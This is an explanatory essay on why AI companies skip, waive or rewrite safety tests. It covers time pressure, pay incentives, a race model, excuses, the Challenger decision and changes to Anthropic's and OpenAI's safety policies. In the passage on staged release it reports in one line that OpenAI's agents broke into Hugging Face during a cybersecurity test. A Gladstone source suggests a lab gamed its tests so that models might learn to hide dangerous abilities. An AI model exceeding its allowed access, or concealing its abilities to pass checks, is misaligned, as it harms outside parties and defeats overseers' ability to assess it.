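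*Time Pressure: A Controlled Experiment of Test Case Development and Requirements Review* (2014), however, found no statistically reliable drop in the quality of work done under time pressure. Mäntylä and colleagues had 54 people write software tests and look for faults in written requirements, with and without time pressure. Under pressure, the participants were much more efficient at writing tests, by 1.28 standard deviations, and moderately more efficient at reviewing requirements, by 0.65. The researchers concluded that moderate pressure for short periods could be useful in well-structured, straightforward work.

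An AI company could reasonably apply this to routine tests, such as running a fixed set of questions and counting the answers. It is less helpful when searching for unknown dangers, because the tester has to invent new ways of misusing the model and can't tell when she has finished. The participants also had no competing work, such as preparing a product for launch, that might have led them to put the tests aside.

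### Robinson's account of OpenAI

In an essay published in The Atlantic in early October 2026, Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take as much care as he thinks it needs to. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

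The 12 launches during his three and a half years at the company average out to about one every three and a half months. If each model followed the invented 20-week schedule, work on the next one would have to start before the current one was out, and a safety team covering both would rarely have a quiet period.

Robinson complained that his team was so busy building and testing systems that it had very little time for larger changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. A team in that position could run every required test and break no rule. But it would have little time to improve those tests, which might gradually fall behind what the models can do.

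Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that Robinson also described the work to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein as frantic, with staff close to their limits and plenty of adrenaline. He compared a launch to a dance in which many teams have to come together at the right moment. With teams this closely coordinated, a tester who needs another week delays all of them. Robinson added that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and deploy them.

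The company replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman said a few weeks before the essay appeared that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

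Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can stop training when it finds a serious danger and still keep its staff too busy between pauses to look for less obvious ones. To find out, an outsider would need to compare the time OpenAI planned for each model's tests with the time the testers had, but OpenAI doesn't publish those figures.

Robinson was well placed to see a rushed launch, because the safety report depends on everyone else's results. But Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he isn't a programmer or data scientist and that his team's job was to explain the models to the public, so he is a better witness to the pace of launches than to the technical quality of individual tests. He also hired a public relations firm to handle the attention his departure would attract, though he says speaking out was his own decision.

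The press accounts of Robinson's essay and interviews describe a general lack of care, not a required test that somebody skipped. Robinson thinks the problem goes beyond individual rules. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he calls for laboratories to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "careful, time-consuming planning" and layers of protection against human error. In a radio interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who checks the wrong box. An airport has other safeguards that catch the mistake. In a laboratory short of time, a second check is easy to drop because it repeats work already done and usually finds nothing.

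### When deadlines and early releases help

Without a deadline, a team might never finish its safety tests. There is always another attack to try on a model, and staff with no due date may turn to more urgent work.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether deadlines help in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). They paid 60 students to find errors in three texts and fined them for lateness. Some students had to hand in one text a week, some set their own dates, and some could hand in everything at the end of three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, and those with only the final deadline found the fewest. The experiment measured real work, and proofreading resembles testing because both involve looking for faults.

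However, the successful deadlines were for the checking itself, and the researchers paid for every error found. A launch date is more like the single deadline at the end, because a team can postpone its tests until it has too little time to run them. It is also a deadline for the product, so a team can meet it without finding any faults.

OpenAI's main argument for moving quickly is what it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches how people use it, and strengthens safeguards when problems appear. Testers can't imagine everything users will try, so some faults will show up only after release. If the company waits and releases a much more capable model all at once, it may discover those faults when they can do more damage.

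Releasing a model to a limited number of customers first can reveal faults that testing misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company then gives the model to 5,000 customers who hold ten conversations each, it can expect the fault to appear about five times. If the fault is a wrong answer about tax, the company can correct it before millions more people use the model.

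Frequent releases could also make a deadline less stressful. Missing a launch matters much less to a team that can wait a few weeks for the next one than to a team with one launch a year. This works only if the company is actually willing to delay a model.

Robinson told WBOI that staged release worked well for chatbots, but that the company now needs far more rigour for agents, which take actions in the world. In the invented example, five wrong answers may be acceptable if they reveal a fault, but five attacks on other companies' computers would not be, because a later repair couldn't undo them. Robinson argues that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

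Staged release also doesn't excuse a team from a test that the rules require before launch. For models with the most dangerous abilities, waiting until release is too late, because they can cause harm while the company is still testing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

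## Pay, product targets and competition as reasons to follow or skip the rules

Executives choose launch dates partly for commercial reasons, so when developers have too little time for a safety test, the reason is often that someone expects the launch to make money. Developers may receive some of that money through bonuses or shares. Their teams may have targets for new users, and their companies have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. The evidence comes from interviews with technology workers, a survey of ordinary businesses, a mathematical model, and the documents Anthropic published before it listed its shares in November 2026. None of it traces a specific case in which someone skipped a test for money.

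### What one skipped test is worth to the people involved

Take a company worth $1 trillion that can launch a model a week early by skipping a safety test. The early launch would earn it an extra $10 million. There is a 1% chance that the test would have caught a fault that, after launch, costs the company $300 million and people outside it $2 billion. The engineer responsible for the test and her product head both own shares, and both would earn a bonus for launching early. (All these figures are invented.)

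| Who | Gain from the early launch | Expected loss from skipping the test | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with $2 million in shares | $30,000 bonus, $20 in share value | $6 in share value | $30,014 gain |
| Product head with $20 million in shares | $100,000 bonus, $200 in share value | $60 in share value | $100,140 gain |
| The company, before bonuses | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million gain |
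| People outside the company | A week's earlier use of the model | $20 million | Loss of almost $20 million |

The engineer also risks punishment, but if its expected cost is $20,000, as in the earlier example, she still comes out about $10,000 ahead. Her shares hardly matter, because neither an early launch nor a $300 million accident changes the value of such a large company much. The bonus is therefore enough to make skipping the rules worthwhile for her, even though most of the expected harm falls on people who have no say in the decision.

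Her shares would matter more if the fault could ruin the company. A 1% chance of losing half their value is an expected loss of $10,000, which would cancel the rest of her gain. Shares therefore give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but very little reason to prevent accidents it would survive.

Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary on the company after its listing. Wealth could make rules easier to follow, since an engineer who no longer needs her salary can refuse an order to skip a test. But she would also worry less about being fired if she wanted to skip the test herself.

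Some employees also fear losing influence. Jeremie Harris runs Gladstone AI, which interviewed laboratory staff for a 2024 report to the US State Department. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, he said many who confided in his team expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public. An engineer who wants to influence the next model's safety may decide not to make enemies over a test on this one.

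### Safety staff who depend on product managers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics, including company employees, academics and consultants, and on observations of industry workshops and training programmes. Many of the interviewees had worked on technology companies' responsible-AI initiatives.

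Researchers found that many companies had published ethical principles but few had changed how they worked. Ethics staff got little support from senior leaders, so they had to persuade engineers and product managers to deal with ethical problems. Companies often released products despite the staff's concerns. Managers also judged progress by numbers, and ethics was hard to quantify.

A product manager whose target is a million weekly users gets no closer to it by delaying the product to correct an unfair result. If she agrees to the delay, she does so as a favour to the ethics team. Such favours depend on personal relationships, which Ali and colleagues found were hard to keep because of frequent reorganisations.

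A release gate should remove this dependence on persuasion, because a product manager can't launch until someone else has approved the tests. The interviews took place before most companies adopted their frontier safety frameworks, and they concerned fairness, while the frameworks deal with dangerous abilities. The researchers heard mainly from people whose advice others could ignore. Product managers might have complained that the advice came too late or was too vague to act on. Persuasion still matters under a modern framework if executives can overrule the safety reviewers, as OpenAI's leadership can.

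Staff at frontier laboratories made similar complaints in the Gladstone interviews. Harris and his colleagues spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person worried that their laboratory was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Harris told TIME that it was difficult to overstate how concerned some staff were about the effect of management's incentives on key decisions.

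One expert with direct knowledge of a laboratory's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests. Developers who know the questions in advance can train a model to pass, but this may only teach it to hide a dangerous ability better. The team then meets its target and has a passing result on record without anyone learning whether the model is dangerous.

That is one person's judgement of an unnamed company, and Gladstone published it before most companies had a framework. But the Axios report of November 2026 found that the worry about managers has lasted.

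Safety teams also compete with other teams for computing power. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The figure is the company's own, covers only one week, and doesn't show whether 6% was enough. If the safety teams needed 50% more before a launch, their share would rise to 9%, and the other research teams would lose about 3% of theirs. That loss is small if they all share it, but if one team has to give up the whole amount while preparing the next model, its manager has a strong reason to object.

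### A survey on speed to market

Gradient Flow, which publishes a technology newsletter, surveyed 351 people about AI governance between February and May 2025. Respondents named pressure to release products quickly more often than any other barrier to better governance. This pressure came up in 45% of answers, ahead of a lack of budget (34%) and a lack of knowledge (33%). Among technical leaders, such as directors and engineering managers, the figure was 56%.

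These percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently choose several barriers. The 45% who chose speed therefore considered it a barrier, but not necessarily the main one.

Pacific AI sponsored the survey, and Gradient Flow recruited respondents through Pacific AI's newsletter, its own newsletter, industry partners and online adverts. The sample wasn't random and probably overrepresents people who care about governance. Respondents worked in industries such as technology, healthcare and education, and only 30% of the organisations had put a generative AI system into production. Few respondents can have faced a decision about launching a frontier model.

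Gradient Flow concludes that nearly half of teams admit to prioritising speed over safety, but people can name speed as a barrier without admitting that they put it first. A compliance officer who insists on every check would name it if her colleagues kept complaining about the delay.

Speed was a barrier for 54% of respondents at small companies and 49% at large ones. The overall figure implies the share was below 40% at medium-sized companies, which were also the most likely to have AI policies and annual training. Written rules may reduce the pressure, or companies under less pressure may have more time to write them.

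### What Anthropic told investors about delay

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026. The State of AI, a website about the industry, points out that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus, so the document deserves more trust than a company blog post. However, liability also gives a company good reason to list every danger it can think of.

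Wang and Soni report that Anthropic linked its revenue directly to releases in a September draft. The company said customers use Claude more because of new models, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also said that safety work was "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

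Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use the models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and make it more likely to default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

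thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. Over ten years, that averages about $865 million a week. Anthropic has to pay whether or not a new model is ready, though a late launch doesn't waste all of this money, because customers can keep using older models on the same computers.

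Anthropic could still afford to wait. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The founders together control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no say in how they run the company. Investors therefore can't vote the founders out for postponing a launch, but they can sell their shares, and any fall in the price would also cost the staff money.

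Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and compliance work. The decision suggests that a company with this much cash can put safety before speed when its leaders want to. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and postponing training is probably easier than holding back a finished model that customers are waiting for.

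Anthropic's leaders seem less willing to slow down for longer periods while rivals carry on. thezvi reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow development on its own and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development, partly because of competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

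### A mathematical model of the race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models how rivalry can lead developers to skip safety measures even when they would all do better by taking them. Two developers race to be the first to reach a valuable technology. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is more than 1. The developers also share an income b from their existing products each round, in proportion to their speed.

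| Own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
| UNSAFE | vb/(v + 1) | b/2 |

The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and two that finish together split it. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has probability d of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

In one of their examples, Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100, v = 1.5 and d = 60%. Averaged over the whole race, the payoffs per round are then:

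| Own strategy | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns 51 a round, with 50 from the prize and 1 from existing products. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is worth 150 a round. It also earns 2.4 a round from existing products, but the 60% chance of disaster reduces its expected total to 61. Playing UNSAFE pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and get 31 each, instead of the 51 each they would have earned if both had played SAFE.

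The researchers then imagine a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. If the prize is large enough, b and c hardly matter, and two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

d > 1 − 1/v

For safe development to spread, the risk has to be higher. Suppose half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer earns B/2W a round when it meets another safe one, and wins no prize when it meets an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − d) × vB/W against a safe one and half as much against another unsafe one. Safe development spreads if

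B/2W > (1 − d) × 3vB/2W

which simplifies to

d > 1 − 1/(3v)

When v is 1.5, developers play SAFE out of self-interest if the risk of disaster is above 78%. If the risk is below 33%, they all earn more by playing UNSAFE. Between these thresholds, they would all earn more by playing SAFE, but UNSAFE spreads anyway.

Dropping the six weeks of testing from the earlier 20-week schedule would make a company about 1.43 times as fast, which gives thresholds of 30% and 77%. Even if skipping the tests saved almost no time, the upper threshold would be 67%, because a developer that is even slightly ahead wins the whole prize.

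A developer in this model also gains nothing by playing SAFE first and then copying its rival's last move, because it is already behind by the time it responds to an unsafe rival.

### How rewards and punishments change the race

Han and colleagues next let safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing a rival slows the punisher too. If the punishment is severe enough to stop the rival, punishers do better than unsafe developers across the whole range from 33% to 78%, even if punishing stops the punishers too.

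Safe developers can also reward each other by sharing staff or knowledge, but this works only if it speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver. In one example, the giver loses 1.5 steps a round and the receiver gains 3. With these numbers and v at 1.5, givers do better than unsafe developers at any risk above 44%. Safe developers who accept help without giving any do better still, so givers remain rare, but givers help safe development spread.

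In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards cost the giver a lot but helped the receiver much more. At low risk, strong punishment, unlike rewards, also discouraged fast development that is worthwhile in the model. The researchers therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and punishments when it is clearly high. The experiment with 264 participants also led to a recommendation to use both, but for individual developers rather than rival companies.

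These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the prize is much larger than ordinary income and that the first developer to finish takes all of it. Developers compete in pairs and copy successful ones. A disaster ruins only the developer that cut corners, so the model leaves out harm to people outside the company, who bore most of the expected harm in the launch example. Counting that harm would lower the 33% threshold. The model also treats each company as a single decision-maker, although an engineer and the executive who sets her launch date may want different things.

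In the real market, a company that falls behind usually keeps earning money. By thezvi's account, Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked some of its AI models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. A company that can expect results like that when it is behind can spend more time on testing than the developers in the model can. But if executives believe that whoever first builds self-improving AI will win everything, they may behave much like those developers.

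### When safety pays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but that Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. A race to the top works only if somebody rewards the safer company.

Customers are the most obvious possible source of commercial pressure to follow or skip safety rules. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers account for about a fifth of its revenue.

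Customers that large can ask for evidence of safety before they buy, and Anthropic would quickly feel the loss of one. But they have the most reason to ask about dangers to themselves. A bank, for example, will want to know whether an AI agent might delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon.

A missed fault can also be expensive to fix. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might discover a model's abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". It also warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Damages can grow with the harm, whereas California's fine is capped at $1 million per violation.

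In the launch example, the company expected to gain $10 million and lose $3 million by skipping the test. If it also had to compensate everyone outside the company in full, its expected loss would rise to $23 million, so it would do better to run the test. But victims would have to trace the harm to the model and win in court. If they recovered less than 35% of their losses, the company would still profit by skipping the test.

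A company's reputation depends partly on its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company therefore has a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful. But it has less reason to be careful itself than if it bore all the damage from its mistakes, because its rivals bear some of it.

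Safety can also attract recruits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a second essay by Amodei, from November 2026, which says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in.

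Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he told the Wall Street Journal the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in customers and recruits believing this. Anthropic was more cautious with investors. It told them it believed that "the market will reward" safe AI, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

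The market can also reward a company only for what outsiders can see. Recruits can read a published safety policy and customers can tell whether a product is late, but neither can tell whether the testers ran all twenty required tests or only five unless the company lets an outsider check.

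## How safety rules lose their force through excuses, routine exceptions and rewriting

An engineer who skips a safety test to earn a bonus may still think the test is a good idea. Most people don't like to see themselves as breaking rules they agree with, so she may need an excuse. Managers can also weaken the rule by granting exceptions until nobody expects the test to happen, and the company can rewrite the rule so it no longer requires the test. The research on excuses covers young offenders and office workers, and the best-known study of exceptions is about NASA. Most of the evidence on rewritten rules comes from the AI companies' own policies.

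### Excuses that leave the rule standing

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders generally accept the law but learn excuses for breaking it on particular occasions. They pointed out that many delinquents felt guilty, admired honest people and considered some victims off limits. This evidence counted against a theory popular at the time, that delinquents had their own values, opposed to everyone else's. Sykes and Matza called the process neutralisation because the excuse cancels the guilt that would otherwise have stopped the person. The excuse therefore has to come before the act, unlike one invented afterwards to feel better.

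Sykes and Matza described five excuses, and later criminologists added more, including the last two in this table. The examples are invented and show what an AI developer might tell herself before skipping a required test.

| Excuse | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "The test computers were full all week, so it's out of my hands." |
| Denial of injury | "The last three models passed, so skipping it won't hurt anyone." |
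| Denial of the victim | "Any company this model could hack should have fixed its software years ago." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The safety committee misses its own deadlines, so it can't complain about mine." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "My team has worked weekends for this launch, and I won't let them down." |
| Defence of necessity | "If we don't launch on Monday we'll lose the contract, so I have no choice." |
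| Metaphor of the ledger | "I've run forty of these properly this year, so I can miss one." |

The appeal to higher loyalties may come easily at a company founded to make AI safe. If its leaders argue that careful developers need to stay at the frontier, an engineer can skip a test to avoid falling behind and believe she is doing it for safety. Nobody appears to have measured how common this is.

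An engineer who makes an excuse for skipping a test still agrees with the rule and might be annoyed if a colleague ignored it, whereas one who thinks the test is useless rejects the rule and may say so openly.

### A survey of office workers' excuses

Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization* (2010), tested whether such excuses predict breaches of computer-security rules. They surveyed 1,449 employees of three organisations. Each read about a worker who broke a rule, for instance by sharing a password, and estimated the chance that they would do the same. The employees also rated how far they agreed with six excuses (all those in the table except denial of the victim) and said what punishment they would expect.

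Employees who accepted the excuses were more likely to say they would break the rule. Once the analysis included the excuses, formal sanctions had no statistically reliable effect on what employees said they would do.

In the expected-cost model, an excuse lowers the discomfort of doing wrong. Suppose an engineer who skips a test faces an expected punishment of $20,000 and discomfort equivalent to losing $35,000. She would need more than $55,000 to skip it, so a $30,000 bonus isn't enough. If an excuse reduces her discomfort to $5,000, she needs just over $25,000, so she skips the test and takes the bonus.

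The expected punishment hasn't changed in this example, and it should still influence her. Its effect may have disappeared from Siponen and Vance's results because an employee with a good excuse expects the excuse to satisfy her manager too, and so doesn't feel threatened. Or the people who accept excuses may largely be those who already thought punishment unlikely, which would make the effects of excuses and expected punishment hard to separate in a survey.

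The study measured what employees said they would do, not what they did. It also asked about excuses and intentions at the same time, so it can't show that the excuses came first, as Sykes and Matza's theory requires. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* points out that the sanctions in this kind of research are typically moderate, not career-ending. An engineer who expects to lose her career over a falsified test record might not trust an excuse to protect her.

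### How exceptions built up before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to trace how the agency came to accept a fault that its engineers had first seen in 1981.

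The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets didn't allow for any damage to the rubber rings that sealed their joints. After the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and that a second ring would take over if the first failed. They classed the erosion as an acceptable risk, and NASA flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

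In 1985, after the primary O-ring in one booster joint failed completely on a flight, NASA imposed a formal constraint that blocked further launches until the problem was resolved. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for each later flight, including Challenger's last, as NASA's procedures allowed him to do.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

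Vaughan named this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had followed the rules, although she had begun her research suspecting, like many people after the disaster, that they had known the danger and broken safety rules to stay on schedule. The waivers that looked like violations to outsiders were an ordinary part of NASA's procedures. In her account, schedules and budgets had shaped what everybody at NASA regarded as normal, so managers didn't feel that they were choosing the schedule over safety.

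Vaughan's account explains the years of small decisions better than it explains the final evening. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives, and he argued against the launch, so the damage had clearly not become normal to him. Vaughan argues that the engineers couldn't support their temperature limit with the kind of figures NASA's reviews required, so managers heard a weak objection to a risk that everyone had accepted many times. Better figures were available. The presidential commission on the disaster found signs of O-ring damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer launches.

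An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose its policy requires 20 tests before each launch, but an authorised officer can waive tests that don't suit a new model. She uses the previous launch as her guide to what is reasonable. (This case is invented too.)

| Launch | Tests run | Fewer than at the last launch | Share of required tests missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | | 0% |
| Second | 18 | 2 | 10% |
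| Third | 16 | 2 | 20% |
| Fourth | 14 | 2 | 30% |
| Fifth | 12 | 2 | 40% |

Each waiver looks minor, and an auditor would find that someone had signed off on every skipped test. If skipping the tests causes a visible accident in one launch out of 50, the company has a 92% chance of completing all four launches with reduced testing without such an accident. Its staff may then conclude that they never needed the skipped tests.

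The threat of punishment might have stopped the Challenger managers if they knowingly broke the rules, but if Vaughan is right, it would have done little, because they didn't think they were doing anything that deserved punishment.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies can also rewrite a rule instead of waiving it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that in earlier versions the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy's change log describes the old promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

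Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are in the industry list, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some situations, mostly involving "highly capable" models, which the policy for now defines as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

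| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon | Yes, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
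| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| A competitor has such a model without strong safeguards | No |

The last row follows from the other three, because the policy contains no promise to delay in that case. A company would also feel the most pressure to launch then.

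Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its danger thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

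Government action had also been slower than Anthropic hoped, as American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. The research institute RAND describes a security standard against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

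In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since made a related argument that shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

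In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. They also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Another objection is that if Anthropic had meant its pledge to depend on what rivals did, it could have written that in 2023.

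### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written an exception into its own rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

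OpenAI reasons that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If anybody could get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a filter on OpenAI's model would prevent fewer attacks. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of several parts of the new framework, including this clause.

Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocks 40%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. The second condition should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether that condition was met, under pressure from the rival's launch. The fourth condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each has to stay above the other, but one careless company can still lower the minimum for everyone else.

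Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the strength of the protections and the risk that other companies' models already pose. A dangerous rival model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

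OpenAI published the clause before using it, which counts in the clause's favour. Anyone who read the framework in 2025 knew that its requirements depended partly on competitors. If OpenAI later lowered its safeguards and met all four conditions, it would be following its rules.

### Whether a rewritten rule is a broken one

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise when it replaced its policy. It didn't break the policy itself, because it withdrew the rule before the rule applied. A company can repeal its own rules whenever it likes, but someone who makes a promise to other people can't normally cancel it alone. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of the pledge, and governments may have relied on it.

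Anthropic can reply that it always intended to revise the policy over time. That is a fair defence of changing a safeguard or a testing method, but a weaker defence of dropping the pause, which would apply when everything else in the policy had failed.

The claim that Anthropic corrected a rule it couldn't keep also needs qualifying. RAND's judgement suggests that the company might have been unable to build the safeguards, but not that it would have been unable to pause, which the old policy required if the safeguards weren't built. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by making a large sacrifice, so it has to argue that keeping it would have done harm.

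That may be true, because if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies took its customers and researchers, the models in use could become more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily check it. The argument has the same form as the defence of necessity in the table of excuses, though that doesn't make it wrong. Unlike an engineer, who usually keeps her excuse to herself, Anthropic published its reasoning where critics could answer it.

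To tell whether a company changed a rule to correct it or to avoid following it, it helps to ask whether the change came before the rule would have applied and whether the company announced it. The table shows the answers for five changes at the two companies.

| Change | Did it come before the rule applied? | Did the company announce it? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens the interval between tests (October 2024) | No, it had just finished a round of tests three days late | Yes, and it admitted the delay | Tests every six months instead of three |
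| Anthropic narrows the security standard for its more dangerous models (May 2025) | Yes, but in the month it first applied the standard | Yes, in its change log | Protection against most other attackers |
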